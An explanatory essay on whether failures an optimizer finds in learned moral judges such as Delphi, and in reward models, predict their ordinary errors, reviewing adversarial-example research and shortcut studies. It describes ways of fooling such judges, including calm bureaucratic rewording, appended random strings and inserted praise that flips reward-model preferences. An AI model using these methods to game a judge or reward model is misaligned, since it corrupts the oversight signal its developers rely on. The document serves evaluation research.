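# Do the failures an optimizer finds in a learned moral judge predict its errors in ordinary use?

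## What a learned moral judge is, and what it would mean to predict its errors

A learned moral judge is a machine-learning model that takes a description of an action, or other text, and returns a moral verdict on it. Its developers train it on verdicts people have given, hoping it will return the verdict people would give on unlabelled cases, but sometimes it doesn't. Developers can wait for these failures to turn up in use, or they can look for them with an optimizer, which is a program or person that keeps altering the input until the judge and people disagree. It is not obvious that the disagreements an optimizer finds help predict the mistakes the judge makes in ordinary use, when nobody is trying to fool it, or the mistakes that build up as its inputs and people's norms slowly change.

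### Delphi, ETHICS and the judges in use now

The best-known judge of this kind is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online as a public demo in October 2021. Visitors typed in a situation and Delphi returned a short verdict. It judged "helping a friend" to be good and "helping a friend spread fake news" to be bad. To build Delphi, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021, *Can Machines Learn Morality?*) took an 11-billion-parameter language model that already had extra training on commonsense questions, and trained it further on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million moral judgments on everyday situations. For each situation, the model learned to produce a class (positive, discretionary or negative) and a few words such as "it's rude".

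Most of the Norm Bank comes from an older dataset, Social Chemistry, in which crowdworkers wrote rules of thumb about situations taken from two Reddit forums, an advice column and a corpus of short stories. The Norm Bank's total of 1.7 million items overstates the number of separate human opinions, because templates turned Social Chemistry's 292,000 rules of thumb into roughly 1.45 million training and test items by rewording them as questions, adding context or negating them.

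Delphi was meant to predict people's moral judgments, with no claim that those judgments are right. The people were a fairly narrow group. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the work, describes the annotators as primarily educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. On held-out examples from the Norm Bank, Delphi agreed with crowdworkers 92.8% of the time. GPT-4, which had no training on the Norm Bank and saw no examples in its prompt, agreed with them 79.5% of the time.

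One of the Norm Bank's smaller sources is ETHICS, a dataset that researchers also use by itself to test moral judges. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, which has more than 130,000 examples in five parts: justice, virtue, deontology (duties and exemptions from them), utilitarianism and commonsense morality. In the commonsense part, the model judges whether the narrator of a short scenario clearly should not have done what he or she did. In the utilitarian part, the model scores how pleasant each scenario is, and the test is whether the scores order pairs of scenarios as people did.

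ETHICS leaves out hard cases on purpose. Several workers relabelled each example, and Hendrycks and colleagues threw out examples with low agreement, so English speakers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain mostly agree on the questions that remain. They also filtered part of the test data adversarially to remove examples that a model could get right from superficial cues.

Few people now train a dedicated model like Delphi. The usual judge is a general-purpose language model with a written instruction asking for a verdict. The instruction is part of the judge, so changing it makes a different judge with different errors. *ProMoral-Bench* (Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues, 2026) tested four models from 2025 with ten prompt templates each. On Scruples, a set of real disputes from Reddit with five possible verdicts, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an accuracy of 0.60 when the prompt included worked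 examples and brief reasoning, and 0.48 when the prompt assigned it a role.

Such judges have three main uses. The first is advice. The Delphi demo received more than four million queries, though its makers insist that it is not fit to be an authority on anyone's daily conduct. In *Beyond Verdicts*, a survey of research on the moral competence of language models, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar note that people already turn to chatbots for moral guidance. The second use is filtering. Jiang and colleagues had a story generator propose several candidate sentences at a time and kept those that Delphi scored as most morally positive. Human raters scored the resulting stories higher for prosocial content than stories from the same generator without Delphi. The third use is supplying a reward when training another model. Researchers have used Delphi in this way to steer agents that were learning to play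 text-based games.

### The human reference, the divergence set and the divergence rate

Some notation will save words later. Let J be the judge and J(x) its verdict on an input x. Let H(x) be the human reference, meaning the verdict that the people whom the judge stands in for would give on x. The divergence set E contains every input on which the two differ by more than a chosen tolerance τ:

E = { x : |J(x) − H(x)| > τ }

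Let P be the deployment distribution, which gives the frequency of each input the judge receives in use. The divergence rate P(E) is the probability that an input drawn from P falls in E. If verdicts are categories rather than numbers, x belongs to E when the categories differ.

H has to be defined for a particular population. Delphi returned "it is normal" for eating with the left hand in India or Sri Lanka, where people regard the practice as unclean. That answer diverges from the judgment of people there, but it may not diverge from that of the American crowdworkers who supplied the labels. H also has to be estimated, usually from a handful of annotators, and the tolerance keeps small differences from counting as errors. Suppose three out of five annotators call an action acceptable, so that H(x) is 0.6, and the judge puts the chance of its being acceptable at 0.4. With a tolerance of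 0.25, the case lies outside E, while a simple majority vote would count it as an error. Jiang and colleagues dealt with the same difficulty by reporting results separately for cases on which all five annotators agreed and cases on which they split.

P depends on what the judge is used for. An adviser's inputs are whatever its users type, and a filter's inputs are another model's outputs. A judge that supplies a training reward scores the outputs of a model that is changing in response to those scores.

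A divergence rate therefore depends on the test as well as the judge. Delphi disagreed with crowdworkers on 7.2% of the held-out Norm Bank examples. When its developers gave it 8,094 statements asserting that some group of people has some human right, and counted every disagreement as an error, the rate was 1.3%. Adding the word "should" to the statements lowered it to 0.2%. None of these is Delphi's divergence rate in deployment.

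Even the logs of the public demo would not be enough to determine that last figure, because many visitors were looking for failures. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, visitors found it easy to prod Delphi into racist, sexist or pro-genocidal verdicts, and the site carried a disclaimer within days. Failures found this way are searched failures, with a human as the optimizer. An ordinary failure occurs in normal use, when nobody is looking for it.

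The direct way to estimate P(E) is to draw inputs from P and have people label them. This is slow when failures are rare, which is why searching for failures is appealing. If a judge diverges on one input in a thousand, a sample of a thousand inputs will contain no divergence more than a third of the time, even though labelling it with five annotators per input takes 5,000 human judgments.

Adversarial search looks for any member of E, whatever its frequency under P. The searcher starts from an action that people would condemn and changes the text to push J(x) towards approval while keeping H(x) the same. The changes may come from an algorithm that swaps characters one at a time, a second language model that rewrites the passage, or a person editing by hand. Unless the searcher includes P in the objective, a failure that users would encounter every day counts the same as one that they would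 almost never encounter.

### Two invented failures

Two made-up cases about the same act serve as examples throughout. The manager of a care home learns that a resident received an overdose and hides it from the resident's family until the inspectors have left. People who understand what happened call this wrong.

In the first case ("the memo"), the judge's input is "Notification of next of kin regarding the dosage variance was deferred, in line with the communications schedule, until completion of the external review." The judge returns "acceptable". In the second case ("the string"), the input is a blunt sentence saying that the manager hid the overdose from the family, followed by twenty random letters. The judge again returns "acceptable", although it returns "wrong" without the letters.

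Ordinary use would surely include texts like the memo, since care homes, insurers and ministries already write this way with no judge in mind. The exact sentence may never recur, but similar texts will. Some evidence also suggests that moral classifiers are open to this sort of influence. BlueDot's *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling* presents a study of classifiers trained on Moral Stories, a dataset of short narratives with a moral and an immoral action in each. Wording that implied a situation already fitted a certain label cut accuracy from 99.8% to 77%. The researchers wrote those test items themselves, so the result is evidence of how far wording can move a classifier, but not of how often people use such wording unprompted.

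The string, by contrast, would almost never appear in the input to a judge that advises people who type in sentences. The judge could fail on every one of the roughly 2 × 10²⁸ sequences of twenty letters, which would make E enormous, but P(E) would barely change because people don't end their sentences with such sequences. Stray characters like these can still appear in text from a bad scan or a careless paste, and a model being trained against the judge's score might find such strings without anyone intending it.

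Real cases can fall between the two. AI Weirdness' *Stealing a giraffe from the zoo* reports that Delphi judged stealing a giraffe from the zoo to be wrong, but okay "if it's a really awesome giraffe". The added words are good English but morally irrelevant. Few people would seriously ask about stealing a giraffe, but people do excuse a theft by praising what they took.

### Four senses of "predict"

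Someone who says that searched failures predict ordinary ones could mean any of four things:

1. Existence: the judge also has ordinary failures.
2. Kind: its ordinary failures are of the same sort as the searched ones.
3. Ranking: of several judges, those that do worse under search also have more ordinary failures.
4. Rate: the results of the search yield an estimate of P(E) itself.

A test on held-out examples had already shown that Delphi diverges on about 7% of them, so a failure found by search adds nothing to the claim that Delphi makes errors. Such a failure would be somewhat informative for a judge that passes its ordinary tests, but a single searched input x still guarantees only that P(E) is at least the probability of x, which is practically zero for the string.

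Predicting the kind of error has the most practical value, because a developer who knows what sort of failure to expect can look for it. It is also the easiest prediction to make true by accident, because with a loose enough description any failure found by search matches some ordinary one. If we describe the string as "twenty random letters flip the verdict", it resembles nothing in ordinary use, but if we describe it as "irrelevant material flips the verdict", it resembles the giraffe and perhaps the memo. A prediction of kind is therefore useful only if the searcher fixes the description before looking at the ordinary failures.

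Anyone choosing between judges needs to know how they rank, and two sound tests can rank them differently. Jiang and colleagues built a second version of their system, Delphi-Hybrid, which combines Delphi's verdicts with explicit moral rules such as "do not kill". The hybrid's accuracy was 3.7% higher than Delphi's on morally charged demo queries that had been difficult for Delphi, but 2.0% lower on a sample from the Norm Bank, which reverses the ranking. The differences are small, and the demo queries came from the public rather than an optimizer, so this example illustrates the problem but is weak evidence of how often it occurs.

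Rate is the most demanding of the four. Accurate error rates for several judges would also give their ranking. But a search could rank ten judges perfectly without showing whether the best of them errs once in a hundred cases or once in a hundred thousand.

### External validity, and the missing experiment

In measurement theory, external validity is the degree to which a test's result holds for other inputs, settings, people or times. All four claims are claims of external validity. The test is a search against one version of a judge, with a particular budget and set of permitted changes, and each claim extends the result to P.

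Content validity is a different property, the extent to which a test's items represent the domain the test is supposed to cover. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter that treats adversarial testing as a form of measurement, points out that attackers who work without a test plan cannot know what fraction of the possible attacks they have covered. Better planning would fix that but would not establish external validity, because even a set of items that covered every possible attack might tell us nothing about performance on other inputs. The chapter therefore models resistance to attack and ordinary accuracy as separate traits and treats the correlation between them as something to measure.

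Ordinary tests of moral judges also have problems with external validity. Of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, 66 used fixed sets of cases and only 14 drew any cases from real life. Almost all gave the model scenarios with the morally relevant facts already picked out. Most such tests would miss a failure on the memo, which is hard only because the phrase "dosage variance" obscures the relevant fact.

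A direct test would run the same search on several moral judges and record the kinds of failure found and how hard they were to find. It would then draw inputs from the judges' actual use, have people label them to identify errors, and compare those errors with the search's failures by kind, ranking and rate. To cover drift, it would repeat the sampling some months later. No known study has done this for moral judges. The available evidence comes from related systems: classifiers that screen for harmful content, reward models (models trained on human preferences, whose scores then train other models), language models in deployment, and image classifiers. Applying this evidence to moral judges also assumes that findings about one kind of system hold for another.

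## The view that searched failures come from the judge's ordinary errors

Perhaps an optimizer succeeds because the judge already makes mistakes in ordinary use. On this view, ordinary inputs sometimes fall in the error set E, and a search finds the member of E closest to its starting text. The memo and the string would then result from the same weakness. The two classic arguments for this view date from 2019 and concern image classifiers. Both are attempts to explain adversarial examples, which are inputs with alterations too slight for people to see that still change the classifier's answer. Tests of similar claims on language models are much more recent.

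### From errors in noise to errors nearby

Random noise also makes image classifiers fail, and researchers had mostly studied this separately from adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argued that the two kinds of failure are the same phenomenon.

Their argument treats an image as a point in a space with n dimensions, one for each number that describes its pixels. Gaussian noise of scale σ adds a random draw from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ to each number. Take an image x₀ that the classifier gets right, and let μ be the share of its noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong. Suppose the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, as it is for a linear model, so that the errors fill the half-space beyond it. The nearest error to x₀ is then at some distance d, measured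 perpendicular to the boundary.

Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry a noisy copy across. That part follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, however many dimensions there are, and the copy is an error whenever it exceeds d. If Φ(t) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) falls below t, then

μ = Φ(−d/σ), and therefore d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

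When μ is 1%, Φ⁻¹(μ) is −2.33, so the nearest error is 2.33σ away.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 dimensions, three for each pixel. A typical noise vector has a length of σ√150,528, or about 388σ, so the nearest error is about 167 times closer to the original image than a typical noisy copy is. The gap is this large because almost all of the noise's length lies in directions that don't affect the answer, while an optimizer can put its whole change in the direction that does. Even if the classifier erred on one noisy copy in a million instead of one in a hundred, the nearest error would be only 4.75σ away.

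Under these assumptions, even a small error rate implies errors very close by, so finding one there needs no special explanation. Real networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked how well the formula held for them. For images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard sets of labelled pictures, they found the noise level at which a network got 1% of noisy copies wrong. They then searched for the nearest error with an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that most worsens the network's answer. For most images, the distance to the error they found was close to the formula's prediction. In one example, a network misclassified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda as a miniature poodle. The formula predicted the nearest such error at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189, while the noisy copies were about 31 away. In another example,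 the formula was off by a factor of two (0.081 predicted, 0.159 found).

They also plotted two-dimensional slices through the space of images. In several of these, the error found by search and an error found by random noise lay in the same connected region.

Noise is not ordinary use, however. Ford and colleagues came closest to ordinary use with a slice containing an unaltered test image that the network misclassified as an elephant. That image lay in the same region as a searched alteration of a different image, which the network also classified as an elephant. This is only one example, and in another slice the searched error and the noise error belonged to different classes. An earlier paper, *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), connected adversarial examples to ordinary test error. It proved, but only for one synthetic dataset, that the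 test error rate limits how far away the nearest error can be, so only a more accurate classifier could be much more robust.

### Moral text has no Gaussian noise and no flat boundary

Neither assumption behind the formula is true of a moral judge. The flat boundary turns out to matter less than one might expect. A theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality covers error sets of any shape. If the error rate in noise is μ, and μ is below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A flat boundary is the arrangement that keeps errors as far from the noisy copies as possible, so a more complicated boundary can only bring them closer. (The theorem is about distances from the noisy copies, whereas the formula was about the distance from the clean image.)

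The Gaussian assumption is harder to give up. Text consists of separate words, so adding 0.1 to the word "deferred" means nothing. People describe the same act in different ways, but nobody has shown that these variations behave like independent draws from a bell curve. The figures of 2.33σ and 388σ therefore have no counterpart for the memo.

A weaker argument does not rely on geometry. Suppose that 1% of the ways people might word the care-home manager's deception would fool the judge. Someone who tries 300 wordings at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. Ordinary errors are therefore easy to find by searching, in text as well as in images.

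The view depends on the opposite inference, from a failure found by search to failures in ordinary use. In the half-space case the formula works in both directions because d and μ determine each other, but this isn't true in general. The error set could be shaped like a needle with its tip almost touching x₀. A search would find the tip, but random noise would practically never land in the needle, and the isoperimetric inequality doesn't rule this out. The string could lie in such a needle. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) cites a case in which adversarial training exposed failures that a learning agent would otherwise have been extremely unlikely to meet.

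Nicholas Carlini, one of Ford's co-authors, makes a similar one-way argument about language models in his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. He argues that if an adversary who is trying to cause a failure can't, then chance won't cause it either. A thorough search that finds no failure is therefore reassuring, but a search that finds one doesn't show how often it would happen by chance.

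In his talk, Carlini also makes an argument that doesn't depend on how often failures occur. He shows a photograph of a tabby cat that a classifier labels correctly with 88% confidence. After a change that people can hardly see, the classifier labels it guacamole with 99% confidence. Carlini says, "No one is going to turn cats into guacamole," but he thinks the example points to a fundamental fact about machine-learning models, that someone can easily make them perform arbitrarily badly.

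This seems right. If an invisible change to a picture of a cat makes a classifier label it guacamole, then the classifier had not reached its original, correct answer in quite the way people do. Similarly, the judge correctly returned "wrong" for the bare sentence about the overdose, but twenty random letters reversed the verdict, so we have some reason to doubt that its way of reaching "wrong" will work for other descriptions of the same act. The guacamole example doesn't show which other descriptions the judge will get wrong, though. To predict that, we need some account of what the model was relying on.

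### Learning from mislabelled pictures

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed such an account. Training rewards a classifier for using anything that predicts the label, whether or not people would use it or even notice it. In their terms, a feature f is any number computed from the input. With the correct label y coded as +1 or −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

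average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

It is robustly useful if the correlation stays positive even when an adversary makes the worst permitted change δ to every input:

average of [minimum over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

The features that matter here help the classifier on ordinary inputs, but an adversary can manipulate them to make it fail.

To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues took ordinary photographs and a standard classifier. For each photograph, they picked a new class at random, made a tiny change that caused the classifier to assign that class, and relabelled the photograph to match. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat", and a person would call nearly all the new labels wrong. They trained a new classifier on only these pictures and tested it on normal, correctly labelled photographs. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes,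 it got 63.3% right. Random guessing would get 10%, and a classifier trained on the original pictures got 95.3%.

A second version of the experiment makes it unlikely that faint but visible traces of the new class, added by the tiny changes, fully explain the result. Here a fixed rule chose the new labels, relabeling every dog as a cat, for example. A classifier that learned from this set what dogs look like would call real dogs cats, so visible features would lower its score on the normal test. The trained classifier still got 43.7% right.

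The tiny changes must therefore have contained patterns that help to classify normal photographs. This directly links searched failures only to the classifier's ordinary successes. But they are also linked to its ordinary errors, because a cue that predicts the label most of the time will mislead the classifier whenever the cue and the label don't match. Such mismatches occur without anyone arranging them in any data where the correlation is imperfect.

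Ilyas and colleagues did not claim that all adversarial examples arise this way. They mention that another researcher constructed examples that use no such features, and from which a new classifier can learn nothing useful. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) dispute how much these features explain. They built similar datasets and tested them with training methods that use no labels. On Tiny-ImageNet, a model trained with labels on the non-robust features alone kept about 65% of the accuracy it would have had with full images. With contrastive learning, which trains a model to recognise altered copies of the same image, it kept 7%. For robust features, the two figures were 88% and 78%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training.

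A shortcut that works only under one training method can still cause both searched and ordinary failures in a judge trained that way, so this weakens the view less than it seems to. But it suggests that failures found in a model like Delphi may not carry over to a judge trained differently, such as a general-purpose language model.

Gorton and Lewis (2025) offer a rival explanation that would weaken this view more. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, they write that there is still no consensus on what causes adversarial examples, and propose that the main cause may be superposition. A network in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap, and an attacker can disturb one by combining small amounts of several others. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that in Gorton and Lewis's toy models,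 vulnerability to attack correlated at about 0.99 with a measure of how many features share each dimension. If superposition is the main cause in moral judges too, many searched failures would come from combinations of unrelated features that seldom occur together in normal text, and we would learn little about ordinary errors from the search. But most of the evidence so far comes from toy models and one image classifier.

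### Calm wording as a shared cue

The memo shows how a shared cue could work in a moral judge. Suppose that people usually report wrongs in blunt or angry language, and that 90% of the calm, procedural texts in a judge's training data describe acceptable conduct because most office correspondence is routine. Tone would then be a useful feature, and a judge that relied on it would do well on held-out examples from the same source. It would also approve of wrongdoing described calmly, and all of its errors on calm texts would be of this kind.

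If an optimizer rewrites blunt descriptions of wrongdoing until the judge approves of them, it will soon find calm wording, because that raises the score. The judge would then be wrong about the rewritten texts and the memo for the same reason, and a developer who noticed what the rewritten texts had in common could predict the judge's error on the memo.

This argument doesn't depend on Gaussian noise or a flat boundary. It supports predicting what kind of errors the judge will make in ordinary use. It also supports predicting that some of these errors will occur, as long as the judge will in fact be given some calm descriptions of wrongdoing. It doesn't support predicting the error rate, which depends on how often such descriptions arrive and how often other cues in them outweigh the tone, because the search measured neither frequency.

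The argument also doesn't cover every searched failure. A string of twenty random letters has no obvious connection to whether an act is wrong, so we have no clear reason to expect a matching error in ordinary use. But looking random doesn't rule one out, since the patterns in Ilyas and colleagues' pictures also looked like noise. Some fragment of the string might happen to occur mostly in texts that annotators approved of.

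### Tests on reward models and language models

Reward models offer the best evidence that judges of text pick up cues like this. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five such cues: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite answers to strengthen one cue while leaving the rest alone. They then compared the preferences of four reward models and three general-purpose language models with those of people. Across the five cues, the models disagreed with the majority of three human raters 39.4% of the time. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time.

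The reward models seem to have learned these cues at least partly from their training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the human comparisons used to train them. When only one of two answers contained jargon, annotators had chosen it 54.4% of the time. That imbalance is slight, but on the rewritten answers the five cues had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's preferences and −0.12 with people's. List formatting was more unbalanced in the training data (65.5%) but caused the least disagreement between the models and people, about 15%, because people liked the lists too.

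These were answers to questions about things like the benefits of exercise, and the researchers chose the cues themselves, so the study doesn't show what an optimizer would find or how the models err on moral questions. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) has a result closer to the memo, in which nobody was trying to fool the model. It describes a reward model trained, as a control in a study of harmful preferences, to prefer the politer of two answers. The politer answers also happened to contain 37% more hedging words. After training, the model's preferences on a separate test set correlated with hedging at 0.26, up from 0.07 before. The harmful answers in that test set hedged more on average, and the model preferred the harmful answer in 9.5% of cases. Hedging may account for this, according to the paper, but the politer answers also differed in other ways (they were 29% longer,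 for example). If hedging is the explanation, someone who added hedges to harmful answers to fool this model would be using the same cue that causes its ordinary errors.

Some test sets would fail to reveal such a cue. *UNMASK* (2026), which describes a method for finding surface patterns that predict labels, applied it to the safety questions in RewardBench2, a standard test of reward models. Apologetic refusals predicted the label, whose odds were 161 times higher when that wording was present. This pattern is in the test set, and a given reward model may not rely on it. But a model that did little more than recognise apologies could score well on many of these questions, and its developers might not find out until someone searched for failures or users ran into them.

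*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested four language models' moral verdicts on everyday dilemmas from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?". Surface edits had comparatively little effect on the verdicts. Retelling the story from another point of view changed them much more, and changing how the model was asked to answer changed them most. If people would judge both tellings of a story alike, then at least one of two conflicting verdicts diverges from theirs. Users often write both kinds of telling, so a search that varied how a story is told would probably find failures of a kind that also occurs in ordinary use. The small effect of surface edits suggests that a search limited to typos and stray characters would find fewer such failures.

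*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) follows Ilyas and colleagues' argument most directly. It attributes the reversals in reward models' preferences after edits that preserve meaning to features that are "predictive yet brittle". In one method, the researchers found the words that most affected the score and had GPT-4o rephrase them until the preference flipped. In another, they added a sentence to the worse answer calling it helpful and safe, and a warning to the better one. They then compared the edited inputs with the originals using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates a model's internal activity into features. The edits that reversed a preference activated a set of features distinctive enough that a simple classifier could detect them.

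This result seems to count against the view that search and ordinary use expose the same errors. If successful attacks activate features that are mostly inactive on normal inputs, they may be exploiting something that normal inputs don't touch. However, the comparison was with inputs in general, and a test of this view needs to check whether the same features are also active when the reward model makes an ordinary mistake.

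A measure from *DynaCF* (2026), a paper on reducing reward models' reliance on shortcuts, could be adapted to find out. Let R be the reward model's score, and let y⁺ and y⁻ be the better and worse answers to a prompt x. The margin is

m = R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻).

*DynaCF* rewrites the better answer to neutralise its tone, formatting or wordiness, then recomputes the margin by which the model prefers it. If the margin drops below zero, the model had preferred the right answer only because of its style. A similar test of a moral judge would start from its ordinary errors rather than its correct answers. A researcher would rewrite the memo in plain language, keeping the facts unchanged, and check whether the judge now returned "wrong". If it did, the calm wording had caused the error. Repeating this for a sample of ordinary errors, using cues that a search had already found, would show how many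 of those errors the search could have predicted.

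## The view that search finds errors ordinary inputs do not reach

An optimizer returns the failures its method can reach, not a random sample from the error set E. Users may almost never meet an error that an algorithm reaches easily. On this view, search favors easily found failures so strongly that we can learn very little from them about normal use, even if the judge also makes plenty of ordinary errors.

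If we run the same search many times, the failures it returns will follow some distribution Q. Ordinary failures follow P(x | E), the deployment distribution restricted to inputs the judge gets wrong. If the search on the care-home judge can only append letters, everything it returns will look like the string, while nearly all of the judge's ordinary failures might look like the memo. Another thousand runs would improve our estimate of Q but not our estimate of P(x | E).

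*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) distinguishes a model's expected risk, its average loss over the data, from its worst-case risk, its greatest loss on any input. A model with a low expected risk can still do arbitrarily badly on some inputs. The divergence rate P(E) is an expected risk in which each divergence counts as a loss of 1. A search gives only a lower bound on the worst-case risk.

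An optimizer can find errors in a model that almost never fails on ordinary inputs. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes a synthetic dataset on which an adversary could reliably find errors in a model whose test error rate was below 10⁻⁸. Someone who gave such a model a hundred ordinary inputs a day would wait more than 2,700 years, on average, for its first mistake. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, gives another example, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes all of an image's pixels in a single step, in the direction that most worsens the classifier's answer. The altered images occupy zero volume in the space of images, yet most undefended classifiers are very likely to get them wrong.

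### Measuring how unusual an attack is

In *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, Rossolini (2026) measured how unusual the failures found by search are for ordinary image classifiers by comparing each attack with random changes of the same size. Ford and colleagues used noise far larger than the distance to the nearest error, so the two sets of results are compatible.

Rossolini tried up to 700,000 random changes on each image and counted the image as an error if any of them made the network misclassify it. Adversarial attacks of the same size caused errors on substantially more images, except when the permitted changes were large.

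To describe what lies between random noise and an exact attack, he defines the directional perturbation risk. Take an image x that the classifier labels correctly as y, and an attack that changes it by δ. Let r be the size of δ and v its direction (δ divided by its length). Draw Gaussian noise z, add κ times v to it, and rescale the sum to size r, an operation written Π. The risk is the probability that the classifier, whose predicted label is ŷ, gets the resulting image wrong:

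R(x; v, κ, r) = Pr[ ŷ(x + Π(κv + z)) ≠ y ]

When κ is 0, the noise has no preferred direction. As κ grows, the noisy copies lean further towards the attack, until in the limit they all coincide with it and the risk R becomes the attack's ordinary success rate. The smaller the κ at which the risk becomes high, the wider the region of errors the attack has found.

The noise z has a length of about √D, where D is the image's number of dimensions. For an ImageNet picture, that length is about 388, so a κ of 5 or 10 barely tilts the noise toward the attack's direction. Rossolini uses κ* = D^(1/4), about 20, as his reference point. At κ*, the average cosine between the noise and the attack's direction is about 0.05, where 0 means no alignment and 1 means the same direction. He chose κ* partly because images with a high risk there also tend to have a high risk under plain noise. This correlation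 falls quickly as κ rises further.

Even so, the error rate under plain noise is presumably lower than the risk at κ*, perhaps much lower. The part of plain noise that points along v is a draw from a standard bell curve, and a draw as high as κ* would occur about once in 10⁸⁶ attempts. The risk at κ* is more useful for identifying fragile images than for estimating how often they will fail.

The experiments used 2,000 ImageNet pictures and estimated each risk from 256 noisy copies. The attacks in the table may change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range. Here, PGD (projected gradient descent) takes 20 steps of the kind that FGSM takes once. Rossolini designed the DN attack himself.

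| Model | PGD: success | PGD: risk at κ* | FGSM: success | FGSM: risk at κ* | DN: success | DN: risk at κ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 100% | 3.1% | 90.9% | 14.4% | 99.5% | 17.8% |
| VGG-16 | 100% | 3.6% | 96.2% | 18.6% | 99.9% | 23.4% |
| WideResNet-101 | 99.9% | 2.0% | 83.8% | 10.0% | 98.7% | 13.1% |
| ViT-B | 100% | 1.9% | 70.1% | 8.1% | 87.8% | 8.2% |

PGD fooled ResNet-50 on nearly every picture, but copies with random noise that leaned towards PGD's changes fooled it only 3.1% of the time. That rate reached 25% only when κ was raised to 165, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.39.

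Increasing PGD from 5 steps to 20 lowered the risk at κ* for all four models in three of the four settings tested. On ResNet-50 with a limit of 4/255, for example, the risk fell from 2.6% to 1.5%. It rose in the remaining setting, which allowed the largest change in straight-line distance. This is fairly direct evidence that a stronger optimizer can select for narrower failures, at least when its objective does not favor wide ones.

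### An attack that prefers wide regions

Rossolini built the DN (directional noisy) attack to favour errors that persist when the pixels shift slightly. At each step, PGD computes how to change the current altered image to worsen the classifier's answer. DN instead makes ten noisy copies, whose changes lean towards the current direction of change (κ = 100) and are rescaled to the same size. It computes how to worsen the answer on each copy, then moves the image according to the average. The first step has no current direction, so DN draws the copies at random from within the permitted range. An error that disappears under a slight shift contributes little to the average, so the search tends to move towards directions in which many neighbouring copies also fail.

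On ResNet-50 this raised the risk at κ* from PGD's 3.1% to 17.8%, and across the four models it raised the risk by a factor of four to seven. DN reached an average risk of 25% on ResNet-50 at a κ of 26. But most of the improvement doesn't require the new method. FGSM, which researchers generally regard as a weak attack, came close to DN on every model and almost equalled it on ViT-B. PGD has the highest success rate of these searches, but its failures are the least representative.

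Even with DN, success was much higher than risk. For ResNet-50, success was 99.5% and risk was 17.8%, although on the much smaller pictures of CIFAR-10, one version of DN reached a risk of 43% in one setting.

In plain or nearly plain noise, the images at high risk were mostly ones on which the classifier already had low confidence. Images it classified confidently were largely safe until κ rose to 50 or more. If moral judges behave the same way, a developer might learn more about how fragile a judge is in ordinary use by listing its least confident verdicts than by attacking its confident ones, and the listing would take much less effort.

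A wide failure isn't necessarily a common one. If any twenty random letters worked as well as those in the string, the failure would be wide by analogy with Rossolini's measure, but would almost never occur in ordinary use. A much narrower failure might occur every day if it involved a stock phrase. The measure depends on which variations we sample. Scher et al. (2022), in *Robustness of Machine Learning Models Beyond Adversarial Attacks*, argue that adversarial robustness isn't necessarily a valid measure of robustness to changes that occur naturally. They propose modelling the changes an application will encounter and calculating how likely these are to alter a prediction. For the memo, that would mean sampling the ways different offices word such a notice.

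### Photographs that nobody altered

If failures found by search predicted ordinary ones, we would expect models that resist attack to cope better with new data. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested this on 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions. One of the test sets was ImageNetV2, which researchers made by repeating the collection of the ImageNet test set with new photographs. Models generally did worse on it than on the original, although people do about equally well on both.

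A more accurate model tends to do better on every test, so Taori and colleagues first removed this effect. From 78 standard models they estimated β(a), the accuracy on the new photographs that one would expect of a model with accuracy a on the old ones. The effective robustness of a model f is the amount by which it beats that expectation:

ρ(f) = acc_new(f) − β(acc_old(f))

If models that score 75% on the old test usually score 63% on the new one, a model that scores 75% on the old test and 65% on the new one has an effective robustness of two percentage points.

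Among the models that differed from the standard ones in their training or design, effective robustness to PGD attacks had a correlation of −0.05 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For robustness to corruptions such as blur, noise and simulated fog, the correlation was 0.24. Knowing which models best withstood the attacks therefore did not help identify those that would do better than expected on new photographs, which is a failure to predict ranking in the terms set out earlier. Accuracy on the old test, an ordinary held-out test, predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly.

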